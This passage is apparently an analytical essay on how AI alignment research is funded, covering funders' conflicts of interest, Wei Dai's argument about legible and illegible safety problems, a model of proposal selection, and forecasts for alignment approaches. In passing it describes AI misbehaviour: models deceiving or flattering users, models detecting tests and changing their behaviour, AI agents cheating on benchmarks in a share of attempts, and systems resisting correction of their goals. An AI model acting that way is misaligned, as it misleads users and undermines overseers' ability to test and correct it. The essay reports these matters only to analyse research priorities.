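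Grantees may also depend on the company for access to its models. OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* advertises a job that includes managing the relationship with OpenAI's business and securing this access. Researchers need access to a model to study it, so the offer would be very valuable to them, but it could also make them reluctant to annoy the company. This doesn't show that the foundation will avoid awkward research, and a foundation that wants OpenAI to succeed for decades has good reason to find problems early. But a funder with this kind of stake is neither a "generalist" nor a "committed donor". Its first published list of grants will be better evidence of what it will support than its mission statement.

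Coefficient has tried to avoid the same conflict. It invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, but Manifund reports that by default neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a stake in them. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys mosquito nets, which announced the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, so its AI funding may indirectly pay for malaria control.

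Tuna and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic. According to a spokesperson cited in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The move does not remove every conflict of interest, because a higher share price could still leave more money for causes they care about.

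Older general foundations have begun funding AI but not alignment research. In October 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) and the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million to help cities improve public services with AI. Rockefeller, which once paid physicists to work on biology, does not appear in a table of alignment funders.

### Money from Anthropic's shares

The bulletin came out before Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and the sale could lead to gifts much larger than the amounts in its table. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three possible sources of these gifts. One is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, into which the company has put 5% of its shares, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November. If the fund gave away 1% of that in a year, it would spend $740 million, more than every funder in the table gave in 2025.

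The second source is the company's staff, about half of whom take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. Its seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, but that promise is not legally binding.

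Alignment researchers may not receive much of this money. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders must wait longer. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for making grants. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the research has commercial as well as public value. The fund is meant for other things, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Employees are perhaps more likely than the fund to support outside alignment work, since many of them know the field, but charities for animals and the global poor are competing for the same money.

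In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on what those companies are worth.

Established donors are also exposed to the value of AI companies. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person who replied passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. In such a crash, gifts from Anthropic's staff, the OpenAI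 Foundation's endowment and the largest private donors' fortunes could all shrink at once, much as the FTX Future Fund disappeared with FTX. Grants from four of these funders would therefore protect a recipient less than grants from four independent ones. Chen also records a reply that this might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI had stalled.

Astralis is unusual in having rules that reduce this dependence. It pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. Its donors may still own AI shares through their ordinary investments.

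## Do funders favour alignment problems they can easily assess?

Alignment funders choose among proposals ranging from tests for flattery, which are fairly easy to judge, to work on agent foundations, which is much harder to judge. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argued that solving only the problems people can easily see might make a catastrophe more likely.

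### Dai's argument

Dai writes about the company leaders and government officials who decide whether to deploy an AI system. Some safety problems are legible to them, and others are illegible because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. (Dai accepts that this is really a spectrum.)

The premises are that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a problem they can see appears unsolved, but may well deploy it while a problem they cannot see remains. Solving a visible problem therefore removes one of their reasons to wait, which brings deployment forward and leaves researchers less time for the hidden problems.

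Suppose leaders will deploy a system once two visible problems are solved, which will take five years, while a hidden problem will take eight. If extra researchers solve the visible problems in three years, leaders deploy the system two years earlier, when the hidden problem is still five years from a solution instead of three.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative value for preventing a catastrophe, much like work on making AI more powerful. Dai would rather people made hidden problems visible, and considers this "almost as good as solving" them, because leaders would then have a reason to wait.

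When readers asked for examples, Dai replied that most AI companies already treat AI helping terrorists build biological weapons as a problem to solve before deployment, but was reluctant to name a hidden problem, expecting most readers to dismiss it as unreal. One reader proposed gradual disempowerment, in which most people lose power as AI systems spread, even if the systems do what their owners want. Another answered that this was obvious to some groups and a non-issue to others, so a problem's legibility can depend on the audience.

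### Would leaders wait?

Several readers doubted the first premise. One called it "the halt assumption" and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to force deployment even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

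If these readers are right, solving visible problems doesn't bring deployment forward, because nobody was waiting for the solutions. Most of the harm Dai describes would then disappear, but so would much of the benefit of making hidden problems visible. Dai fairly replied that the argument still holds for problems that do delay deployment, but this covers much less research. One reader gave the example of the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a model because this document was mediocre, so a philosopher who improved it would make the model better without bringing its release forward.

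Visible problems also need solving, since a system can do enormous damage through a known flaw. Solving some of them may help researchers solve hidden ones. Dai attributes this objection to Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. On this view, researchers needed to practise on current models before they could align much more capable systems. Dai questions how much solving the later problem depends on solving the earlier one. Another reader thought RLHF had made the hidden problems worse.

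Dai also advises people to move on once a problem becomes legible, if other problems are still hidden. But problems often become easier to solve at that point, because researchers can reproduce them in experiments, so someone who followed the advice might leave just as their work was becoming most productive. One reader also suspected that many neglected alignment problems are neglected "for good reason", and worried that Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent ones.

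The argument is most convincing for problems that leaders are waiting to see solved. AI help with making biological weapons is probably one of them. Flattery probably isn't, since companies have released many chatbots that flatter their users.

### From leaders to funders

Dai mentions funders only once, suggesting that problems hidden from leaders are also more likely to be hidden from researchers and funders, and so neglected. This is plausible, but it needs its own argument because funders make a different decision. A leader who overlooks a problem may deploy a dangerous system, while a funder who overlooks it fails to pay for research that another funder might still support. Funders can also hire advisers who know the field, and some committed donors began giving because of problems that few others took seriously.

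However, a funder that sees a problem must still tell good proposals from bad ones. A donor who is convinced that agent foundations matters may have no idea which of two mathematicians to support. That difficulty alone can lead a funder to favour research that is easier to judge, even if it has no prejudice against the rest.

### An illustration with 100 proposals

A hypothetical funder receives 100 alignment proposals, 50 easy to assess and 50 hard. True values follow the same bell curve in both groups, with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The funder scores every proposal on the same scale, and its scores correlate with true value at 0.8 for the easy proposals and 0.2 for the hard ones.

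A sensible funder doesn't take an unreliable score at face value. The less reliable the score, the closer its best guess should be to the average:

Expected value = 50 + correlation × (score − 50)

An easy proposal that scores 65 has an expected value of 50 + 0.8 × 15 = 62. A hard proposal with the same score has an expected value of 50 + 0.2 × 15 = 53. Expected values therefore have a standard deviation of 8 points among easy proposals and 2 among hard ones, although true values vary equally in both groups.

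If the funder can afford ten grants, it picks the ten proposals with the highest expected values, so a proposal needs an expected value of about 56.7 to be funded. An easy proposal reaches this with a score of about 58, which one in five gets. A hard proposal needs a score of about 84, which only one in 2,600 gets. The funder therefore almost always picks ten easy proposals, even though on average five of the ten best proposals are hard.

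With more grants to give, the funder has to lower its cut-off, and more hard proposals get through:

| Grants | Easy proposals funded | Hard proposals funded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 17 | 3 |
| 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 40 | 23 | 17 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |

At 50 grants the cut-off is 50 points, the average. Half of each group lies above it, so the funder takes 25 of each.

This only works if the funder is willing to spend the whole budget. Suppose it refuses any proposal with an expected value below 55, because it thinks it could do that much good by funding cancer research instead. About 13 easy proposals pass, and usually no hard ones. The funder makes about 14 grants at most, whether it can afford 20 or 50, and spends the rest elsewhere. A generalist is especially likely to have a fixed bar like this, since it always has other fields to fund. A larger budget also doesn't help if it attracts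 proportionally more applicants, because 50 grants among 500 proposals produce the same mix as 10 among 100.

If the funder reserved five of its ten grants for hard proposals, the average expected value of its grants would fall from about 61 to 59. An even split would be best only if hard proposals were worth nearly 8 points more than easy ones on average. A committed donor might believe this if, for example, it thinks other funders have neglected the most important problems.

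Looking for rare, spectacular successes would also change the choice. Of two proposals that score 64, the easy one has the higher expected value, but the hard one is about three times as likely to be worth 80 points or more, because the funder knows so much less about it. (Both chances are tiny, at roughly 0.1% and 0.3%.)

Better judgement would help even if funders kept the same aims. If the correlation for hard proposals rose from 0.2 to 0.5, they would receive two or three of the ten grants.

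Real reviewers may also be prejudiced. In one biomedical experiment, reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores. Outsiders would need to see rejected proposals to find out whether alignment funders behave like the one in the example, and funders seldom publish them. Some evidence does exist, though, on how well experts can judge this kind of work.

### How consistently do experts judge proposals?

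In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models could judge safety research, so they first measured how far human researchers agree. They used an AI model to write 135 proposals for experimental safety research, starting from real proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

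Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Before the discussions they agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion alone did not increase agreement. Agreement reached 68% where the first researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, but that covered only 65 of 353 comparisons.

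For their final test, they kept only these confident judgements, required a gap of at least two points between the proposals, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with estimated human agreement of 77%. A more common measure of agreement gave 83%, but they could apply it to only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

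The 77% therefore describes unusually clear cases, but a funder must also decide on proposals that leave its reviewers unsure. In the illustration, two assessors with independent errors would put a random pair of easy proposals in the same order about 72% of the time, and a random pair of hard ones about 51% of the time. The researchers' first judgements, at 53%, were much closer to the figure for hard proposals, although every proposal was for experimental work, which funders supposedly find easier to assess.

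This comparison is rough. An AI model wrote and filtered the proposals, so they may have been more alike in quality than real applications. A reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. All ten researchers came from two organisations, which could have raised agreement without making their judgements more accurate.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, a problem that more time could fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Some of these disagreements may last until somebody does the research. In another 21%, they disagreed about how important, feasible or novel the work was, or how to weigh these qualities.

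Experiments are easier to judge once someone has run them. *TasteVal* (2026) tests research judgement on tasks that people attempt with fixed computing power and time. Its standard for human experts is the best attempt on each task, so the experts do not have to agree. A funder may be no better at choosing between proposals for experiments than between proposals for theory, but it will probably find out sooner if it has chosen badly, which would help it decide whom to fund next.

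Theoretical work often has no such result to wait for, but experts can still assess the arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects 951 criticisms of positions in AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Raters judged whether each criticism was clear and correct, whether it addressed something central to the position, and how much it weakened that position. They did not have to decide which side was right.

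In one test, four people rated 52 criticisms and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings in meetings for seven or eight hours. On a combined measure from 0 to 1, each person's initial ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on average, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. Only three large disagreements remained. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a criticism was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

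The raters who ended up agreeing had all taken part in the same discussions, so the result doesn't show that outsiders would agree with them. Cooper and colleagues told raters not to change their scores just because others disagreed, but some pressure to conform is hard to avoid. A sound argument also doesn't guarantee that a research programme will produce useful results. Still, the meetings took perhaps 40 person-hours, which is little time for a foundation considering a million-dollar grant for theory.

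### Should funders demand legibility?

Weak work is easier to expose when its claims are easy to check. For example, some of Weaver's grantees studied a supposed glow from dividing cells, which other scientists could also look for. A flawed definition of a goal might survive much longer if only a few friends of its author understand it.

Outsiders can also check measurable work without trusting the person who did it. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends giving AI systems safety tasks with a numerical result that anyone can verify, such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Even an untrustworthy AI could do these tasks, because people could measure how well it did. The same reasoning applies to a grantee the funder has never met.

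This matters in a field as small as alignment, where funders, advisers and grantees often know one another. If only insiders can recognise good work, a donor can't easily tell whether those insiders are recommending the best researchers or their friends. Kochi made a similar complaint about a malaria "cartel". One reader who otherwise liked Dai's argument asked how anyone could tell which people working on illegible problems were making progress and "which are just wasting time".

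But a demand for measurable results can change the question researchers ask. frmsaul concedes that people still have to decide which numbers matter, and that some problems are hard to quantify. One such problem is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A researcher who has to report a measurable advance every year will probably test the technique on today's models instead, because that is easier to measure, just as a health funder can measure the effect of bed nets more easily than that of nurses. The results may be accurate but provide little evidence about the systems that originally worried the funder.

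A funder could instead ask theorists for reasons that outsiders can examine, without requiring measurable progress. For instance, a mathematician working on a new definition of a goal could describe a case in which the old definition fails and explain what would show that the new one fails too. The funder could pay critics outside the mathematician's circle to respond in writing, and judge the exchange as Cooper and colleagues judged theirs. This would catch some weak work and make favouritism harder to hide. It would also encourage researchers to explain obscure problems to people who had never noticed them, as Dai recommends. People whose ideas were too new to explain well would still be at a disadvantage, and a funder might want to keep some small grants for them.

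## Which alignment approaches stand to gain or lose

If funders favour research they can easily assess, some kinds of alignment work should attract much more new money than others. Grants from 2025 and 2026 partly fit this prediction, but theorists from established disciplines did better than it suggests.

### Six approaches

Researchers who test for dangerous behaviour put a model in situations where it could do harm, such as lying to a user or helping with a weapon, and record how often it does. Interpretability researchers might look for activity inside a model that appears whenever it states something false. Others develop training methods that change behaviour, for example by rewarding a model for contradicting users who are wrong.

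Theorists from established disciplines apply existing mathematics to alignment. A complexity theorist might ask which claims made by a powerful system can be checked by a much weaker one. Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, is one of the main topics in agent foundations. A system whose only goal is to win chess games would win fewer if its developers gave it another goal, so it has a reason to resist the change. Researchers on this topic look for goals that would not give a system such a reason. Philosophers ask which values AI systems should follow, and whether the systems have experiences, in which case their welfare would matter too.

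An approach should appeal to an outside funder if researchers can measure its progress on current models, it meets an existing discipline's standards, it can absorb large sums, and it produces results within a grant period. The table scores each feature from 0 (hardly) to 2 (fully).

| Approach | Measurable now | Fits a discipline | Absorbs large sums | Results in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
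| Training methods | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Testing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Theory from established disciplines | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Philosophy, including AI welfare | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent foundations and corrigibility theory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These are rough judgements, and some are debatable. Testing loses a point because a statistician or psychologist would ask whether a test measures what its name suggests, and there is no good answer for many tests of AI models. Interpretability researchers can show that altering some internal activity changes a model's behaviour, but it is harder to show that they have fully explained that behaviour. Theorists and philosophers mostly need salaries, while experiments on large models can use almost any amount of computing power.

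The totals also give the four features equal weight. A funder with a billion dollars to spend in a year may care most about how much money an approach can absorb, while a university research council may care more about the approach's standing in a discipline.

### What the Alignment Project funded

The British-led Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for its first round, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Ten projects that funders or grantees have described publicly give some idea of the mix. UK AISI describes three of them and Brooks the four Canadian ones. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany and Principled Agents, a small research group, each describe one. The last is described in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which acknowledges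 money from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving.

| Researchers | Subject | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Institute | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Testing |
| Bei Jiang | Estimating the risk of very rare failures | Testing |
| LawZero | An AI system designed to be safe and easy to inspect | Training methods |
| Linglong Kong | Whether corrective training is a reliable safeguard | Training methods |
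| Team behind *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | Adding alignment material partway through training | Training methods |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Incentives and memory in AI systems | Established theory |
| Zhijing Jin | Guarantees for groups of AI systems, using game theory | Established theory |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Making the outcome of training more predictable | Established theory |
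| Yonatan Kahn | Using simulated physics data to study how models learn | Established theory |
| Principled Agents | Theory of corrigibility | Corrigibility theory |

Four of the ten projects fall under established theory, more than in any other category. Jiang and Kong also plan to apply existing statistics, so classifying by method instead of purpose would raise that number to six. None of the ten is mainly about interpretability or philosophy. They are not a random sample, because UK AISI chose its three examples to show the range of its portfolio and another four are simply the Canadian projects.

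Theory did well partly because UK AISI set out to attract it. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sorts its questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so newcomers can go straight to a familiar subject. An economist can therefore apply without first becoming an expert on AI. Bergemann and Morris, for example, already study how rules and information affect people's choices. They will now study "memory design", which relies on developers' ability to deliberately make an AI system forget things, something an employer cannot do with staff.

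Some of the theory projects also include experiments. Silverstein and Ganguli's method adjusts a model during training so that the result should follow a known probability distribution. They will test it at a meaningful scale and check whether better predictions give developers more control over what a model learns. Jiang's project shows what theory can add to testing. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of showing no failures, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 failures daily.

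The grant terms suit some projects better than others. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, provided grantees report on agreed milestones, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Milestones are easier to set for an experimenter, who can promise to finish a set of tests by June, than for a mathematician looking for the right definition. A small group without savings may also struggle to pay salaries before the money arrives.

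### What Schmidt Sciences asked for

Schmidt Sciences, the generalist funder with the longest record in alignment, asked for more experimental work. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out the funder's priorities for 2026: explaining and forecasting misbehaviour, developing tests and training methods that still work in new situations, and overseeing systems that are more capable than their overseers or interact with one another. The accompanying call offered up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and more for ambitious projects, over one to three years.

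Some of its questions overlap with agent foundations, such as when "goal" is a useful description of what drives a model. But it frames this as a question about trained models, which researchers can answer with experiments. It also notes that most work on overseeing superhuman systems has been theoretical, and aims to "catalyze empirical" research on the subject.

The agenda shows how a funder can make an obscure problem measurable. It cites Jan Kulveit's work on gradual disempowerment, then suggests testing whether an intervention preserves human agency by measuring how much better a person and an AI system do when they work together. The experiment is useful, but people could do better work with AI and still lose influence over their governments and employers.

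Schmidt Sciences doesn't fund work just because it is easy to measure. In its call, it says it tends to reject benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) whose designers can't argue convincingly that they measure the right thing. It also excludes general capability tests with no clear link to safety, and work that looks for new ways to trick models without advancing the science of robustness.

Schmidt Sciences ran a separate interpretability pilot, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million, but only for work on deceptive behaviour. It wanted methods that outperform alternatives with no access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a lie detector that examines the model's internal activity would have to catch more lies than a second AI system that only reads the model's answers. A researcher who wants to understand how a model does arithmetic would have to apply elsewhere.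 Schmidt said meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment.

Other funders also lean towards experiments. The AI companies' safety fund gave 11 grants worth more than $5 million after calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation and synthetic content. Committed donors showed a similar preference before the generalists did. In an earlier $15.7 million round, Open Philanthropy asked for projects that worked with deep learning systems, the kind behind today's chatbots, and sorted grants under headings such as interpretability, measuring risks and improving human feedback.

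### The Corrigibility Research Fund

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started a fund in 2026 because he thought corrigibility was badly neglected. Peter McCluskey, a long-time donor to alignment research, provided the money. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 for the year. Manifund reports that by November the fund had paid $132,000 in grants and $75,000 in prizes. Those payments total $207,000, less than the average grant in Schmidt's 2025 round.

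Harms agrees with the fund's donor that the problem is important, but he wants work that is "legible and relevant to the people making decisions about real systems". He is unlikely to support theory he considers too esoteric, or ideas that are incompatible with machine learning.

Even a fund devoted to corrigibility spent only 30% of its first-round grant money on formal theory. More than 100 people applied, asking for about $2.5 million in total, and *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* describes the eight winners. About $58,000 went to projects that train models or build benchmarks, $40,000 to formal theory, $20,000 to a study of models' internal activity, and the remaining $14,000 to educational games and a small pilot study.

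One of the winners, the undergraduate Ben Saudek, had spent the summer writing theoretical essays that Harms found useful. Harms was surprised when Saudek then applied for money to train a model. He hoped the project would not distract Saudek from theory, but gave him $3,000. Saudek may have just wanted to try an experiment, but applicants can drift towards measurable work even when the funder would happily pay for something else.

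The prizes avoid part of the problem of judging proposals, because Harms can read the finished work before awarding them, but they are less help to someone who needs a salary while doing the work. The applications suggest that the field could use more money than it gets, though $2.5 million is tiny compared with what funders could spend on experiments with large models.

### When AI systems do the research

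AI systems may soon do much of the research that funders find easiest to assess. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and shared their results.

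Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the remaining gap to perfection that a method closed:

Share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 0.9 of the gap on one test and 0.4 on another would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A method that made no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall, which made it hard to win by doing well on only one benchmark.

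The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, an agent trained an early version of a more capable model, which scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winner was also the best of about 150 attempts, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates its quality. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

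An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost at most $960. For each problem, roughly four human ideas cost up to about $5,000. The agents tried about 35 times as many methods for a fifth of the price, leaving out the cost of chips and of building the benchmarks.

Cheaper research can still raise total spending, but if the price of trying a method falls by 99%, funders would have to pay for more than 100 times as many attempts. That seems unlikely for a known problem with good benchmarks. The agents tended to settle on one kind of method for each problem, and 98% of their attempts to reduce flattery used variations on a single technique. After a few hundred attempts, further similar ones would probably add little.

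The money could move to work the agents cannot yet do cheaply. When they optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so each problem needs several good benchmarks. People also have to check for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 2.4% of attempts. Some failures appear only when a model works for days, so experiments on them are slow and expensive. Other failures have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them yet.

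Total spending on measurable problems will probably keep rising, and more of it will go to computing power and better tests. A grant for a person to invent another method for reducing flattery will add less, because a company could have its own AI agents do that work. Outside researchers are already adapting. For example, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used AI, under supervision, to come up with ideas and run experiments. Theory could become cheaper too, wherever researchers can state a problem precisely enough for a computer to check the proof, though choosing the right definition would remain harder to automate.

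### Could universities and committed donors rescue theory?

The Alignment Project, a fund run by a government institute, is the best evidence that theory may do better than its scores suggest. It gave Principled Agents £132,000 for corrigibility theory, or about $177,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. That is more than the Corrigibility Research Fund, which was created to support such work, gave its first eight grantees combined.

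Academic recognition can also help. Rubi Hudson, who founded Principled Agents, has published at AAAI and ICML, two major AI conferences. One of the papers describes how to modify a goal so that an AI system no longer has a reason to avoid updates. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln advise the Alignment Project, and both endorse the search for provable guarantees. The involvement of people like them could help a young theorist convince a university department that alignment is serious work.

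However, grants do not provide permanent jobs, and Weaver's project grants left biophysics an "orphan subject". Even a group that wins a competitive grant can still run out of money while it waits for the next call. Principled Agents had money only until the end of November 2026, and the AI Security Institute had expected to open another round in the summer of 2026 before it changed its plans.

Academic support may also favour theory that already looks like economics or computer science. Economists accepted Kahneman and Tversky's work much more readily than Simon's. Universities could likewise welcome proofs about corrigibility and ignore less formal attempts to define what a goal is. Committed donors could pay for what universities leave out, but they do not always choose the least fashionable work. Coefficient's grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is almost 50 times what the Corrigibility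 Research Fund had paid out by November.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are rough judgements. They concern money from outside the AI companies.

| Approach | Forecast | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Receives more generalist money than any other approach | 55% | Another approach receives more in generalists' published alignment grants |
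| Interpretability | Most new generalist money is for detecting deception or monitoring models | 65% | Most of it pays for general work on how models function |
| Training methods | Fewer grants pay people to find new methods against problems with good benchmarks | 60% | The number of such grants is higher in 2028 than in 2026 |
| Established theory | Most newcomers return to their old subjects when their grants end | 60% | Most still publish on alignment without a new alignment grant |
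| Agent foundations and corrigibility theory | No generalist opens a programme of $5 million or more for it | 85% | One does |
| Philosophy and AI welfare | No general science or humanities funder opens a call specifically on AI welfare | 75% | One does |

Testing most resembles the measurement of disease that the Gates Foundation paid for. Test scores could help funders compare AI risks, as DALYs helped them compare illnesses. Unlike a disease, however, a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. If the ELLIS Institute team finds that this is common and hard to prevent, funders will have less reason to trust the scores.

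The closest historical case to interpretability is the ultracentrifuge, an instrument whose value Rockefeller's trustees could easily see. Schmidt's focus on deception may do less harm than it seems, since methods developed for one purpose can work for another, as X-ray methods developed for proteins later did for DNA. However, biologists had decades to improve their instruments while proteins stayed the same. AI companies replace their models every few months, so an interpretability method could become obsolete before its grant ends.

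AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models behave well, so funders may leave research on training methods to them, much as Weaver left most nutrition research to other funders. The comparison is weaker where companies keep their methods secret, because outsiders would still need grants to find out which methods work, even if AI agents run most of the experiments.

Theorists from established disciplines are in a similar position to Weaver's physicists and chemists, some of whom changed fields for good. But Weaver's programme lasted 18 years, while many of the new alignment grants last only one or two. The theorists may therefore be more likely to follow the British scientists who drifted back to their old topics after their grants ended. Some may also have only relabelled their existing work, as many nanotechnology researchers did. New university posts in alignment theory would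 be a good reason to abandon this forecast early.

Agent foundations has most in common with Drexler's version of nanotechnology, which lost out when the government defined the field more broadly. "Alignment" has broadened too, and now includes training chatbots not to flatter people. Unlike Drexler, corrigibility researchers can test some of their ideas with existing technology. AI companies are also interested. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* counts sixteen mentions of corrigibility in the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave.

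Philosophy could fade from alignment as anthropology faded from cognitive science, though generalist funders do pay for philosophers to work on AI. Schmidt Sciences' *Humanities & Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI)* planned 15 to 25 grants of $100,000 to $800,000 in 2026 for projects that bring together experts in AI and the humanities. AI welfare, unlike anthropology, has a few donors of its own, but outsiders can find little information about their programmes. Manifund lists AI welfare among Macroscopic's interests, though the foundation's only named AI programme is on governance, and Longview's private fund for digital minds has no working web page.
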